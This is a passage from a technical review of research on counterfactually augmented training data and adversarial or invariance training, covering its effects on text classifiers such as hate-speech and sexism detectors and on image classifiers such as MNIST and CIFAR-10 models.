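The next table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on datasets other than the one used for training. All methods had training sets of the same size. The "paraphrases" column is for a method that uses a contrastive loss with paraphrases made by translating a text into another language and back, and no label-changing edits.

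| Model and task | Ordinary data | Paraphrases, contrastive loss | CAD, cross-entropy | PairCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 85.4 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 87.1 | 89.3 | 87.7 | 89.9 |
| BERT, inference | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 55.6 |
| RoBERTa, inference | 64.7 | 65.9 | 63.8 | 66.8 |

PairCFR has the highest average in every row, but RoBERTa gets most of the gain over training on ordinary data even without label-changing edits. The edits seem to help BERT more.

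Training on CAD again lowered accuracy on negation. On a negation test, RoBERTa scored 52.5% with ordinary data, 45.8% with CAD and 55.2% with PairCFR. BERT scored 41.0%, 35.4% and 39.2%, so the new loss recovered only part of BERT's drop.

Fan and colleagues had proposed a different remedy. Their method looks for features that predict the label in the same way in the original data and in CAD, which should recover relevant features that the editors did not change. It also trains the model to represent the spurious features of an original and its edited copy similarly. They report improvements of 1.0% to 5.9% on other datasets. When Qiu and colleagues re-tested the method with four models on two tasks, it did better than ordinary training on CAD in five of the eight cases and worse in three.

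### More varied edits

The linear model suggests a more direct solution, which is to edit more of the relevant features. Joshi and He tried this while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. They started with only insertions and added one type of edit at a time. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the variety increased.

Qiu and colleagues instead increased the number of edited copies per SNLI example from one to four. The average accuracy of T5, another language model, rose from 58.6% to 64.5% on five tests outside SNLI. This is weaker evidence for variety, because the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples. T5 averaged 61.2% when trained on 20,000 ordinary examples, but almost all of the edited data's advantage came from a single test, which checks whether a model relies on how many words the two sentences share. T5 scored 67.1% on that test with the edited data and 52.9% with ordinary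 data. On the other four tests, the difference was at most 1.5 points.

Some edited copies may reduce a model's performance. When Qiu and colleagues left neutral examples out of the contrastive loss, BERT's average score rose from 53.9% to 55.6%. They think neutral sentence pairs are too diverse to share a pattern that a model could learn.

Howard and colleagues let their language model rewrite reviews freely instead of requiring minimal edits. This may be why its copies did better than the crowd workers' on most tests outside film reviews. Freer rewriting produces more varied language, but it also makes irrelevant features more likely to change along with the label, which weakens the cancellation described above.

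People may not need to edit many texts by hand. The method in *Robustifying Sentiment Classification by Maximally Exploiting Few Counterfactuals* needs human edits for only 1% of the film reviews. It generates the other edited copies automatically, as points in the model's internal representation space rather than as readable text. On other sentiment datasets, this method improved accuracy by 3% over doubling the ordinary training data.

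### Edits written by language models

Language models can now write many edited copies cheaply. Results from 2026 suggest that this works well for sentiment and topic classification but much less well for natural language inference, where CAD had already given weak results.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, present a method called iFlip. A language model edits a text, and a BERT classifier checks whether its own prediction has changed to the target label. If not, the language model tries again, up to five times, using feedback such as which words had the most influence on the prediction. To test the copies as training data, Wang and colleagues had OLMo2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, write them. The iFlip column gives the range for six kinds of feedback, and all figures are accuracy in per cent:

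| Task and test set | No copies | iFlip copies | Human-written copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, originals | 77.9 | 87.9–93.1 | 92.7 |
| Film reviews, human-edited | 50.1 | 71.1–90.9 | 91.3 |
| News topics, originals | 66.9 | 77.9–81.8 | not available |
| SNLI with edited premises, originals | 40.9 | 37.4–40.4 | 42.3 |
| SNLI with edited premises, human-edited | 33.4 | 27.0–33.0 | 50.9 |
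| SNLI with edited hypotheses, originals | 40.9 | 37.5–44.1 | 58.4 |
| SNLI with edited hypotheses, human-edited | 33.9 | 33.8–36.9 | 57.0 |

On film reviews, the best model-written copies were about as useful as human-written ones. On SNLI, model-written copies helped little or not at all, and those with edited premises lowered accuracy, although human-written copies with edited premises helped. The baselines are low, and there was no comparison with adding the same number of ordinary examples, so part of the gain on reviews and news may come simply from having more data.

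A likely reason for the failure on SNLI is that iFlip accepts an edit when BERT changes its prediction, whether or not the correct answer has changed, so some copies may have the wrong label. Even on film reviews, the share of successful flips was a poor guide to how useful the copies were. With written feedback, 98.4% of the edits changed BERT's prediction, but training on them gave only 72.0% accuracy on human-edited reviews. With feedback from LIME, which estimates each word's influence, 96.8% of the edits changed the prediction, and accuracy was 90.9%.

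*SALAD* (2025) also uses a language model to write copies with flipped labels, but includes them in a contrastive loss. For natural language inference, it uses only switches between entailment and contradiction and leaves out neutral examples, as Qiu and colleagues did in their best-performing version.

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports experiments that trained models on model-written copies in several languages and tested them on human-edited examples. For SIB200, a topic-classification dataset, accuracy on these examples generally improved in all the languages. For XNLI, a multilingual inference dataset, it fell consistently in English but rose noticeably in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili when the training data included copies in several languages.

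## Does training only on label-changing edits make a model over-sensitive?

Training only on label-changing edits can teach a text classifier to rely heavily on the words that editors tend to change. Those words may then sway its predictions even where they don't affect the correct label. But the classifier can't learn to switch its answer at any small change, as one might worry, because it processes one text at a time and can't detect that a text is an edited copy of another.

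### How an edited word becomes a trigger

Suppose we have ten hateful comments about Ruritanians (an invented nationality), and we make each one harmless by replacing only the name. These are the first two rows of the table:

| Comment | Name | Hostile phrase | Label | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ruritanians are ruining this town" | yes | yes | hateful | 10 |
| "Potholes are ruining this town" | no | yes | harmless | 10 |
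| "Ruritanians run the bakery" | yes | no | harmless | 10 |
| "My cousins run the bakery" | no | no | harmless | 10 |

In the first 20 comments, the name predicts the label perfectly. The hostile phrase appears in all of them, so it doesn't help predict the label. A model that flags every mention of Ruritanians gets all 20 right. A model that flags only the name and the phrase together also gets them right, but the data give no reason to prefer it. Qiu and colleagues showed that the usual training loss puts more weight on edited features, so here it favours the name.

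We now add the last two rows, which form ten label-preserving pairs. Flagging every comment that mentions the name is then right for only 30 of the 40 comments, while flagging only comments that contain both the name and the phrase is right for all 40.

It would be easy to credit the pairs for this, but the harmless mentions did all the work. If we add only the third row, the name rule gets 20 of 30 comments right. If we add only the fourth, it gets 30 of 30, because the swapped copies contain no Ruritanians. (Had we swapped in another group's name, the copies would have been harmless mentions of that group, and might have protected it.)

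A label-changing edit to the phrase instead of the name would also have worked. It gives "Ruritanians are enriching this town", another harmless mention. If we edit the name in five of the hateful comments and the phrase in the other five, the name rule gets 15 of the 20 comments right and the combined rule gets all 20, without any label-preserving pairs.

### Triggers in real detectors

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, sorted real edits along these lines. They call what a classifier should detect, such as sexism, the "construct". A construct-driven edit acts on the construct directly, by changing a gender word when the construct is sexism or an identity word when it is hate speech. For example, one editor turned "Females should not commentate on sport" into "AI should not commentate on sport".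 A construct-agnostic edit uses a more general method, such as adding a negation or, for sexism and hate speech, changing emotional words.

The researchers sorted the edits with word lists, which gave the right answer for 89 of the 100 pairs they checked by hand. About 79% of the sexism edits changed a gender word. Only 23% of the hate speech edits changed an identity word, while 55% changed an emotional one. (An edit can do both.)

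They then compared the word weights of simple linear classifiers (logistic regression) trained with and without edited copies. Adding the copies raised the sexism detector's weight on "women" from 3.67 to 6.08 and on "woman" from 2.39 to 4.31. "People" became a stronger sign of a harmless post, and "adults", "kids" and "grownups" joined the 20 strongest such signs. For hate speech, the signs of a harmless post came to include "food", "cars" and "foxes", presumably because editors had replaced mentions of the groups with these words.

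Sen and colleagues considered the heavier weights on gender and identity words an improvement, since these words have more to do with sexism and hate speech than "football" does. Training on the edited copies also raised BERT's F1 score on data from other sources, from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism and from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech. But a gender word is relevant only in combination with what the post says about that gender, and a heavy weight on the word alone can make a model flag harmless posts.

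In the same study, the researchers also tested for over-sensitivity more generally. They replaced words with synonyms, or the names of people and places with other names, and kept the labels. In five of six comparisons, BERT's F1 score fell no further when it was trained with edited data than when it was trained without it. The exception was hate speech with synonyms, where the score fell by 8 points with edited data and 2 points without. These results give little sign that training on label-changing edits makes a classifier react to small changes of every kind.

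### False positives on posts that mention a group

The sexism detector described earlier comes from a 2022 study in which Sen and colleagues looked specifically for false positives on harmless posts that mention a group. Their sexism data had 1,244 sexist and 1,610 non-sexist originals, plus 912 copies in which crowd workers had made a sexist post harmless, but no copies edited in the other direction. The hate speech data had 6,524 hateful and 5,767 harmless originals. Experts had edited these in both directions, producing 5,096 hateful and 5,852 harmless copies.

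The researchers trained BERT and logistic regression either on originals alone or on a mix of originals and copies. The hate speech mix was about half originals and half copies. The sexism mix was 50% sexist originals, 25% non-sexist originals and 25% non-sexist copies.

They used two kinds of test, neither of which included edited copies. The first consisted of posts from other datasets that contained a gender word (1,178 sexist and 1,046 harmless) or an identity term (625 hateful and 865 harmless). The second was HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short test cases, including harmless words that look like slurs. For sexism, they used the 509 cases that concern women. The results are in per cent:

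| Test and task | Model | Harmless posts flagged: originals only | Harmless posts flagged: with copies | Harmful posts missed: originals only | Harmful posts missed: with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity posts, hate speech | BERT | 36 | 43 | 44 | 24 |
| Identity posts, hate speech | Logistic regression | 12 | 31 | 93 | 53 |
| Identity posts, sexism | BERT | 16 | 37 | 64 | 33 |
| Identity posts, sexism | Logistic regression | 19 | 29 | 71 | 56 |
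| HateCheck, hate speech | BERT | 24 | 8 | 35 | 13 |
| HateCheck, hate speech | Logistic regression | 45 | 50 | 47 | 28 |
| HateCheck, sexism | BERT | 32 | 49 | 57 | 41 |
| HateCheck, sexism | Logistic regression | 32 | 60 | 65 | 32 |

The false positive rate rose in seven of the eight comparisons. On a platform that removes flagged posts, this could silence people reporting abuse against their own group.

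BERT's results for hate speech on HateCheck were the opposite. Sen and colleagues found that the model trained only on originals flagged sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the model also trained on edited copies got right. The word weights from 2021 suggest why. Without edited copies, the logistic regression model's strongest sign of hate speech was "love", and its strongest sign of a harmless post was a swear word. Neither stayed among the top 20 once the training data included edited copies. Most of the hate speech edits changed emotional words, and many probably left the group's name in place, as in the edit that praises Ruritanians.

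### Over-sensitive, or just readier to flag?

In every row of the table, the models trained with copies also missed fewer harmful posts. A model that flags more posts of every kind will have more false positives even if it is no worse at telling sexist posts from harmless ones. We can estimate how much of the rise this explains.

Suppose a model gives each post a score and flags those above a threshold, and suppose the scores of harmful and harmless posts follow two normal curves of equal width. Let the model trained on originals catch a share *t*₁ of harmful posts and flag a share *f*₁ of harmless ones. If we lowered its threshold until it caught the same share *t*₂ as the model trained with copies, its false positive rate would be

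Φ(Φ⁻¹(*t*₂) − Φ⁻¹(*t*₁) + Φ⁻¹(*f*₁)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For BERT and sexism on the identity posts, this gives 42%, which is higher than the 37% that the model trained with copies had. For hate speech, it gives 58%, compared with an actual 43%. Across the eight comparisons, the only one in which the copies come out worse is BERT on the sexism cases from HateCheck, and the difference there is small (47% and 49%). So on posts from new sources, a greater readiness to flag could account for nearly all of the rise.

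Greater readiness to flag posts can't fully explain the rise in false positives on posts from the same source as the training data. Sen and colleagues also tested the sexism models on 886 such posts with gender words. Logistic regression missed 26% of the sexist posts whether or not it was trained with the edited copies, but its false positive rate rose from 24% to 44% with them. BERT's rose from 21% to 41%, while the share of sexist posts it missed fell from 17% to 9%. The formula attributes about 13 points of BERT's 20-point rise to readiness to flag, leaving 7 unexplained.

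The make-up of the sexism data may explain both effects. Sexist posts were 44% of the originals but 50% of the mix, which by itself encourages flagging. The edited copies also replaced half the harmless posts in the mix. Ordinary harmless posts sometimes mention women, but editors had usually changed or removed the gender word in the copies, so the mix had fewer harmless mentions of women. A model could become quicker to flag "women" because of this shortage, the edited copies themselves or both, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

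It also doesn't directly measure over-sensitivity as defined earlier, because that requires pairs in which the correct answer stays the same. The researchers didn't report false positive rates for harmless posts *without* gender or identity words either. If those rates rose just as much, the words are probably not the cause.

### Would label-preserving pairs fix it?

Sen and colleagues compared kinds of label-changing edit but didn't test label-preserving pairs as a remedy. They trained models on data in which 20% of the examples were construct-driven copies, construct-agnostic copies or an equal mix of the two. There were too few copies of some kinds to use a larger share. On HateCheck, BERT had the highest false positive rate when trained with construct-driven copies, for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, the mix reduced false positives without lowering the F1 score. On the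 identity posts, the ranking was less clear.

BERT's false positive rates differed modestly on posts from the training source. For sexism, the rate was 29% with construct-driven copies, 27% with construct-agnostic ones and 25% with the mix. For hate speech, the rates were 8%, 0% and 2%, but 8% is only about three of roughly 40 harmless posts. These results fit the Ruritanian example, in which editing the phrase as well as the name was enough to break the name rule.

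Two older studies from Google teams help separate harmless mentions from swapped copies. Neither used label-changing edits, but both studied a similar problem in toxic comment detection. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and models gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man".

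Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained such terms and assumed they were harmless. A check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5%. They chose enough passages for each term to bring its share of toxic examples into line with the rest of the data at each text length, and made no swapped copies.

They measured the result by adding up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. This total fell by 29%, but it rose by 5% when they added 4,620 random passages instead. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. So adding harmless mentions of the terms can reduce the problem without any pairs, though it didn't eliminate it.

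Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tested swapped copies. They replaced identity terms in training comments with other identity terms and kept the original label, toxic or harmless. In one version, they simply added the copies to the training data. In another, they added a penalty to the loss,

λ|*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)|,

where *g* is the model's score before its conversion into a probability, *x* and *x*′ are the two versions of a comment, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first three rows below give the average difference in predicted toxicity between a harmless comment and its swapped versions. The last two give the predicted toxicity of single sentences, and the penalty column is for λ = 5:

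| | Ordinary training | Swapped copies added | Penalty on differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real comments, terms used in training | 0.140 | 0.127 | 0.002 |
| Artificial sentences, terms used in training | 0.180 | 0.226 | 0.004 |
| Real comments, new terms | 0.091 | 0.087 | 0.076 |
| "Some people are gay" | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| "Some people are straight" | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Adding the copies as ordinary examples narrowed the gap only slightly for real comments and widened it for artificial ones. The penalty nearly eliminated the gap for terms used in training, but most of the gap remained for new terms. A label-preserving pair therefore seems to do much more when the loss compares its two versions than when they are added as separate examples, because ordinary training doesn't use the fact that they are a pair.

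The penalty also made the detector miss more toxic comments. Among toxic test comments with identity terms, it missed 83 that the ordinary model had caught and caught 20 that the ordinary model had missed. For 27 of the 83, one of the researchers judged that swapping the identity term could change the correct label. For example, "That's so gay" uses the term as an insult, while "That's so straight" does not.

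These studies started from ordinary data, so they can't show what either remedy would do for a model already trained on label-changing edits. A later section describes a closer comparison, a reward model trained without neutral pairs.

### When language models write the edits

Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) came closest to a follow-up in *People Make Better Edits*. They had three language models write label-changing copies for sexism and hate speech, then used the copies to train RoBERTa-based detectors. Human-written copies gave the best results on new sources for hate speech, and a mix of human and machine-written copies did best for sexism. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, was the best of the three models.

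Many of the machine-written copies had the wrong label. Two of the researchers checked 100 copies from each model for each task and found that ChatGPT had failed to flip the label in 14% of cases for sexism and 42% for hate speech. Sometimes it refused to write a hateful version, and a few of its refusals got past the filter and were included in the training data with the label "hate".

ChatGPT also tended to delete identity words. For example, it changed "Women have more intuition than men" into "People have different levels of intuition regardless of gender". Sen and colleagues estimated how easily a detector could learn each copy's label. They found that labels were easier to learn for harmless copies that removed a gender word and for hateful copies that added an identity word. This suggests that editing in both directions wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem with the sexism data.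 If editors remove identity words to make posts harmless and add them to make posts hateful, both kinds of edit strengthen the link between those words and hate.

The researchers warned that this could lead to more false positives, but they reported only F1 scores for the detectors. No one appears to have repeated the 2022 measurements with a large language model as the detector. Such a model was trained on far more harmless mentions of women and Muslims than BERT was, so a few thousand edited posts might do less to make it flag posts just for containing those words.

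## What goes wrong when a model is trained only on edits that should not matter?

A model trained only on label-preserving edits can learn to ignore edits that change the correct answer. Researchers have measured this with handwritten digits and sentence pairs. The harm was severe in some experiments and absent in others, and part of it arose because the training treated some label-changing edits as harmless.

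Jacobsen points out that a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but useless. Real models stop well short of this extreme, but they can become less sensitive to changes that should alter their decisions.

### Ordinary training leaves blind spots too

Models can already be under-sensitive before anyone trains them to ignore edits. Jacobsen and colleagues showed this with an image classifier that can run backwards, because each set of final values corresponds to exactly one image. The classifier's answer depends only on some of these values, the class scores. The researchers combined the class scores of one image with the remaining values of another and ran the network backwards. The pictures it produced looked mostly like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first. A similar attack worked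 on a standard classifier that can't run backwards.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which trains a model to find enough evidence to predict the label, but not to use all the evidence. In one test, they added to each training digit a pixel whose position revealed the class. A standard network made no errors on the training digits but misclassified 73.8% of test digits when the pixel was missing.

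Their remedy adds a second classifier, which is trained to predict the label from the values that the first one does not use. The network is trained to make this second classifier fail, which pushes evidence about the label into the values that the first classifier uses. In the pixel test, the remedy cut the reversible network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7%.

Because of these blind spots, a model's under-sensitivity is evidence against invariance training only if it is greater than that of the same kind of model after ordinary training.

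### Why no fixed radius works

Image researchers usually teach models invariance through adversarial training. For each training image, a program searches for a small change that makes the model do as badly as possible, and the model then trains on the changed image with the original label. The change must stay within a fixed radius, often a limit on how much any pixel may change. The method therefore assumes that no change within the radius alters the correct label.

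Tramèr and colleagues explain why this assumption fails. They call a distance *aligned* with the correct labels if, for every input *x*,

dist(*x*, *x*₁) < dist(*x*, *x*₂) whenever *O*(*x*₁) = *O*(*x*) and *O*(*x*₂) ≠ *O*(*x*).

In words, everything with the same correct label as *x* is closer to *x* than anything with a different one. If the condition fails anywhere, there is distance-oracle misalignment. (The "oracle" *O* is whatever supplies the correct labels, in practice usually people.)

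The number of changed words is a misaligned distance for film reviews. Suppose that changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" reverses a review's verdict, while moving the story from Paris to Rome changes six words and leaves the verdict alone. Training the model to keep the same verdict within a radius of six words covers the change of city, but it also teaches the model to label the "dreadful" version positive. A radius of zero covers neither edit, so the model may still change its verdict when the city changes. Any radius from one to five has both faults, because it includes the change to "dreadful" but not the change of city.

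The same problem occurs with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then made a second copy of the original by adding random noise that is hard to see. By a standard measure of distance, both copies are equally far from the original. A model that gives the same answer after any change of that size must give the same answer for the pineapple as for the goldfinch.

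A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfectly aligned one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Given such a distance, we could keep one labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of the nearest example, which would always be correct. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we could build an aligned distance by setting it to 0 for two inputs of the same class and 1 for all other pairs. The proof doesn't rule out an imperfect distance that improves on the current ones, or checking edits one at a time.

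### Digits that people read differently

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. To make a label-changing edit, their program rotated, shifted and resized training digits of other classes to find a close match for the original, then changed the original to look more like the match. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results.

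The largest edits could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 37% of the automated edits and 88% of the hand-made ones, at least 70% of the people who saw the edited digit agreed on a new label.

Another team had built a classifier with a mathematical guarantee for changes of this size. For at least 87% of test digits, no such change could make it abandon the original, correct label. But its answers matched people's on only 60% of the automated edits (63% in another passage of the paper) and 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof is sound, but it guarantees that the model will keep the original label even when people read the edited digit differently.

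Even the 60% overstates the classifier's performance, because it includes automated edits that didn't change what people saw. The classifier kept the original label for 96 of the 100 automated edits, so it switched to the correct new label at most four times.

The next table compares three other classifiers, with results in per cent. "Attacked digits" are digits changed by a search for the model's errors, and the original label counts as correct. "Label-changing edits" are the automated edits that changed people's answers, and the new label counts as correct.

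| Classifier | Attacked digits, limit 0.3 | Label-changing edits, limit 0.3 | Attacked digits, limit 0.4 | Label-changing edits, limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 33 | 0 | 51 |
| Binary-ABS | 77 | 0 | 60 | 8 |
| Adversarial training, radius 0.3 | 92 | 0 | 7 | 16 |

The figures for label-changing edits come from only about 21 images at the lower limit and 37 at the higher one, but the differences are large. Binary-ABS shows how a defence can cause the problem. It turns every pixel black or white before classifying the digit, which removes most small changes. Jacobsen points out that this kind of rounding can also make a 1 and a 4 identical if the strokes that distinguish them are faint enough.

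The harm extended beyond the training radius, so wrongly labelled edits inside the radius can't explain all of it. A network trained with a radius of 0.2 got only 6% of attacked digits right at a limit of 0.3, so it had gained almost no protection there. It still did worse than the ordinary network on label-changing edits of 0.3 and above. Tramèr and colleagues found some harm even with radii below 0.1, where few edits could plausibly turn one digit into another.

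Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in a smaller, later experiment, reported in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They tested a small network on 100 digits edited by hand to change the correct label. Adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on these from 80.0% to 57.9% and raised its accuracy on attacked digits from 0% to 88.9%. Accuracy on unedited digits fell only from 99.9% to 96.2%, so testing on those alone would have missed most of the damage.

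### Why the training data do not correct the error

A model can fit the training set while ignoring many changes that should alter its decision, as long as no two training digits of different classes lie within the radius of each other. But the model is also too tolerant on new test digits, so Tramèr and colleagues looked for features that would make this tolerance useful for classification.

They illustrate the idea with a simple task. The correct label is the sign of a feature *x*₁, which is always +1/2 or −1/2. A second feature, *x*₂, is always +1 or −1. In the real world *x*₂ barely predicts the label, but in the curated data used for training and testing it matches the label, say, 99% of the time.

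Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.99, which is enough to flip the sign of *x*₁ but not *x*₂. If we still count the original label as correct, a classifier that uses *x*₂ keeps its 99% accuracy under attack, while one that uses *x*₁ fails every time. Adversarial training with this radius therefore favours the shortcut, *x*₂. But when the attacker flips *x*₁, the correct answer changes, and the output of the classifier that uses *x*₂ stays the same.

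The number of bright pixels may play a similar role in MNIST. It helps identify an 8 in that dataset, and small changes to the pixels barely affect it, but people don't recognise an 8 that way.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest addressing this with data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training examples. If the copies have random values of *x*₂, the model has to use *x*₁. These copies are also label-preserving edits, but they vary a feature that people already know is irrelevant, instead of covering everything within a radius.

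To test this on MNIST, the researchers slightly rotated and shifted each digit before adding the worst-case noise. This made it harder for models to learn to tolerate very large changes, and their answers matched people's more often on label-changing edits. Even with this augmentation, the models trained with large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

### Colour photographs

The problem also appears outside MNIST, which is an unusually simple dataset. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and the usual radius for it is 8/255 of the brightness range. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) doubled this radius in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. With standard adversarial training, accuracy on unedited photographs fell from 81.1% to 64.9%. Three other methods lost between 5 and 9 points.

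At the larger radius, an attack can make a frog look partly like a deer, but the model is still trained to answer "frog". The size of the edit needed to change the class also varies between photographs. Addepalli and colleagues found that low-contrast images changed class under smaller edits than high-contrast ones.

Their own method therefore treats two kinds of change differently. It trains the model to keep its prediction when a measure of visual similarity has kept the changed image close to the original. For changes that might alter the class, it trains the model towards a mixture of its predictions for the original and for a more heavily changed version, so the prediction can move partway towards the latter.

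On a large network, this method had about the same accuracy on unedited photographs as the best earlier method (85.3% and 85.4%). Against attacks at the doubled radius that mostly leave the class recognisable, accuracy rose from 30.9% to 35.3%. The researchers didn't measure how often the model gave the new correct answer when the class had changed.

Even the usual radius, 8/255, is too large for some photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked 10,000 test images at this radius, and their best model misclassified 2,629 of them. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled those images. By the study's criteria, 727 no longer fitted their original label. For 39% of these 727, most of the human raters chose the same label as the model.

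Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the whole attacked test set, assuming they correctly labeled every image that the model did. A model could score much higher only by keeping the original label on images where people see something else, so near the top of the scale the benchmark rewards under-sensitivity. The exact human score is uncertain because the estimate relies on three raters, all from the team.

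### Synonyms and antonyms

In text, the usual label-preserving edit replaces words with synonyms. Chen and colleagues studied a training method called SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms at every training step and keeps the label. It picks the synonyms by comparing word vectors, lists of numbers that reflect the contexts in which a word appears. The distance between these vectors is also misaligned, because words with quite different meanings can appear in similar contexts.

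The researchers used the inference dataset MNLI and a set of question pairs from Quora, where the task is to spot duplicates. They attacked each model with synonyms and with antonyms. The synonym attack can replace many words and succeeds if the model's answer changes. The antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the answer stays the same. For the antonym attack, they used only examples in which an opposite was likely to change the correct label.

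Each cell shows the success rates (%) of the synonym attack and the antonym attack, in that order. Lower is better for both. A2T is a more conventional form of adversarial training, and the last column shows results for a method described below.

| Model and task | Ordinary training | A2T | SAFER | Balanced training (triplet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 36.6 / 57.5 | 21.7 / 56.5 | 10.6 / 63.3 | 25.7 / 34.3 |
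| RoBERTa, MNLI | 30.9 / 55.9 | 19.8 / 56.8 | 10.0 / 67.2 | 27.5 / 33.0 |
| BERT, Quora | 21.2 / 44.9 | 14.7 / 36.3 | 4.8 / 50.1 | 15.7 / 16.2 |
| RoBERTa, Quora | 18.9 / 40.5 | 13.0 / 42.4 | 4.9 / 46.1 | 16.9 / 13.0 |

SAFER raised the antonym attack's success rate by 5 to 11 points in every row. BERT's accuracy on unedited MNLI examples hardly changed (83.8%, compared with 84.0% after ordinary training).

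Some of the antonym "successes" are correct answers. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one sentence praises the weather and proposes going out, and the other recommends outdoor activities. Replacing "great" with "bad" in the first sentence doesn't affect whether the second follows from it, because the proposal to go out is still there. Such cases inflate the antonym figures for all the training methods, so they probably don't explain the differences between the methods.

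### Cases with little or no harm

Training only on edits that should not matter doesn't always make a model worse at detecting edits that should. A2T reduced synonym errors without consistently raising antonym errors. The antonym attack's success rate stayed within 2 points of the rate under ordinary training in three comparisons and was almost 9 points lower in the fourth.

A2T also gave less protection against synonyms than SAFER did, so invariance training may raise antonym errors only when it is strong. SAFER lowered synonym errors further and raised antonym errors more with smaller batches (fewer examples per training step), which fits this explanation. But A2T and SAFER differ in other ways, and the experiment can't show which difference matters.

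Chen and colleagues also tried adding or removing a negation, such as changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it". As SAFER reduced synonym errors, errors on these negation edits rose for the Quora questions but did not rise significantly on MNLI.

One possible reason is that an antonym swap looks more like the training edits than an added "not" does. Dong and Qin's graph networks fit this pattern. Learning to ignore one kind of attachment made them less responsive to another kind but hardly affected their response to a changed number. But the Quora result shows that the harm can also spread to edits of a different form.

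A third training method, FreeLB, reduced accuracy less. It makes small worst-case changes to a model's word vectors instead of replacing the words. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) found in *CLINE* that FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews altered by a synonym attack from 88.7% to 91.9%. It lowered BERT's accuracy on edited reviews from contrast sets from 89.8% to 87.7%. On SNLI, the gain was 7.5 points and the loss 1.6. RoBERTa lost only 0.4 and 0.6 points on the contrast sets, which could easily be chance.

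BERT misclassified one film review only after FreeLB training. The review is full of fond words about the Muppets, and just a few phrases condemn the film. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat those phrases as noise.

BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and neither their error rates nor the size of the cost need carry over to the much larger models of 2026. Some newer tests do at least measure both errors. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one for models that score how well a caption fits an image. It measures how much the score moves when a caption is paraphrased, and how often the original caption outscores one with a wrong object, colour or number. But it tests finished models, so it can't show what invariance training does to them. (Training language models to answer consistently when a prompt changes in irrelevant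 ways raises the same concern, which a later section takes up.)

### Balanced adversarial training

Chen and colleagues' remedy, balanced adversarial training, uses both kinds of edit. For each input *x*, a program makes a version *x*⁺ with synonyms and a version *x*⁻ with an antonym. The training then acts on *d*, the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts. The pairwise version of the loss is

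*L* = *L*(classification) + α*d*(*x*, *x*⁺) + β max(0, *m* − *d*(*x*, *x*⁻)).

The term with α pulls the synonym version towards the original. The term with β pushes the antonym version away until it is at least a margin *m* from the original. The triplet version combines the two:

*L* = *L*(classification) + λ max(0, *d*(*x*, *x*⁺) + *m* − *d*(*x*, *x*⁻)).

Here the antonym version has to be farther from the original than the synonym version is, by at least *m*. Chen and colleagues measure *d* on a scale from 0 to 1 and got the best results with a margin of 1. With that margin, neither expression inside a "max" can be negative, so the triplet loss is the same as the pairwise loss with α = β = λ. Any difference between the two losses' results should then come from the weights or from chance. The difference was small for BERT on MNLI, where the pairwise version had a synonym success rate of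 26.7% and an antonym success rate of 35.5%.

In all four rows of the table, the triplet version did better than ordinary training on both attacks. It was still much worse than SAFER against synonyms. For BERT on MNLI, the synonym attack succeeded 25.7% of the time against the triplet version and 10.6% against SAFER. Adding label-changing edits therefore gave a better compromise between the two attacks, but it lost much of the protection that training on synonyms alone had provided.

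The researchers also varied the weights for BERT on MNLI. Putting more weight on the label-preserving pairs (a larger α, with β fixed) made the model more vulnerable to the antonym attack, while putting more weight on the label-changing pairs (a larger β, with α fixed) made it slightly more vulnerable to the synonym attack.

Rauter and colleagues tried a similar combination on digits, using 500 automated label-changing edits that ten people had relabelled. When they trained an ordinary network on both kinds of edit at once, it classified 79.0% of attacked digits and 71.0% of label-changing edits correctly. When they did adversarial training first and then trained on the label-changing edits, it got 52.1% and 67.0%. The results fluctuated during training, and each was measured on 100 test images.

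The source of the labels made a far larger difference than the order. When Rauter and colleagues trained the ordinary network on label-changing edits, its accuracy on unedited digits was 95.0% with labels assigned by people and 7.9% with labels assigned by the editing program.

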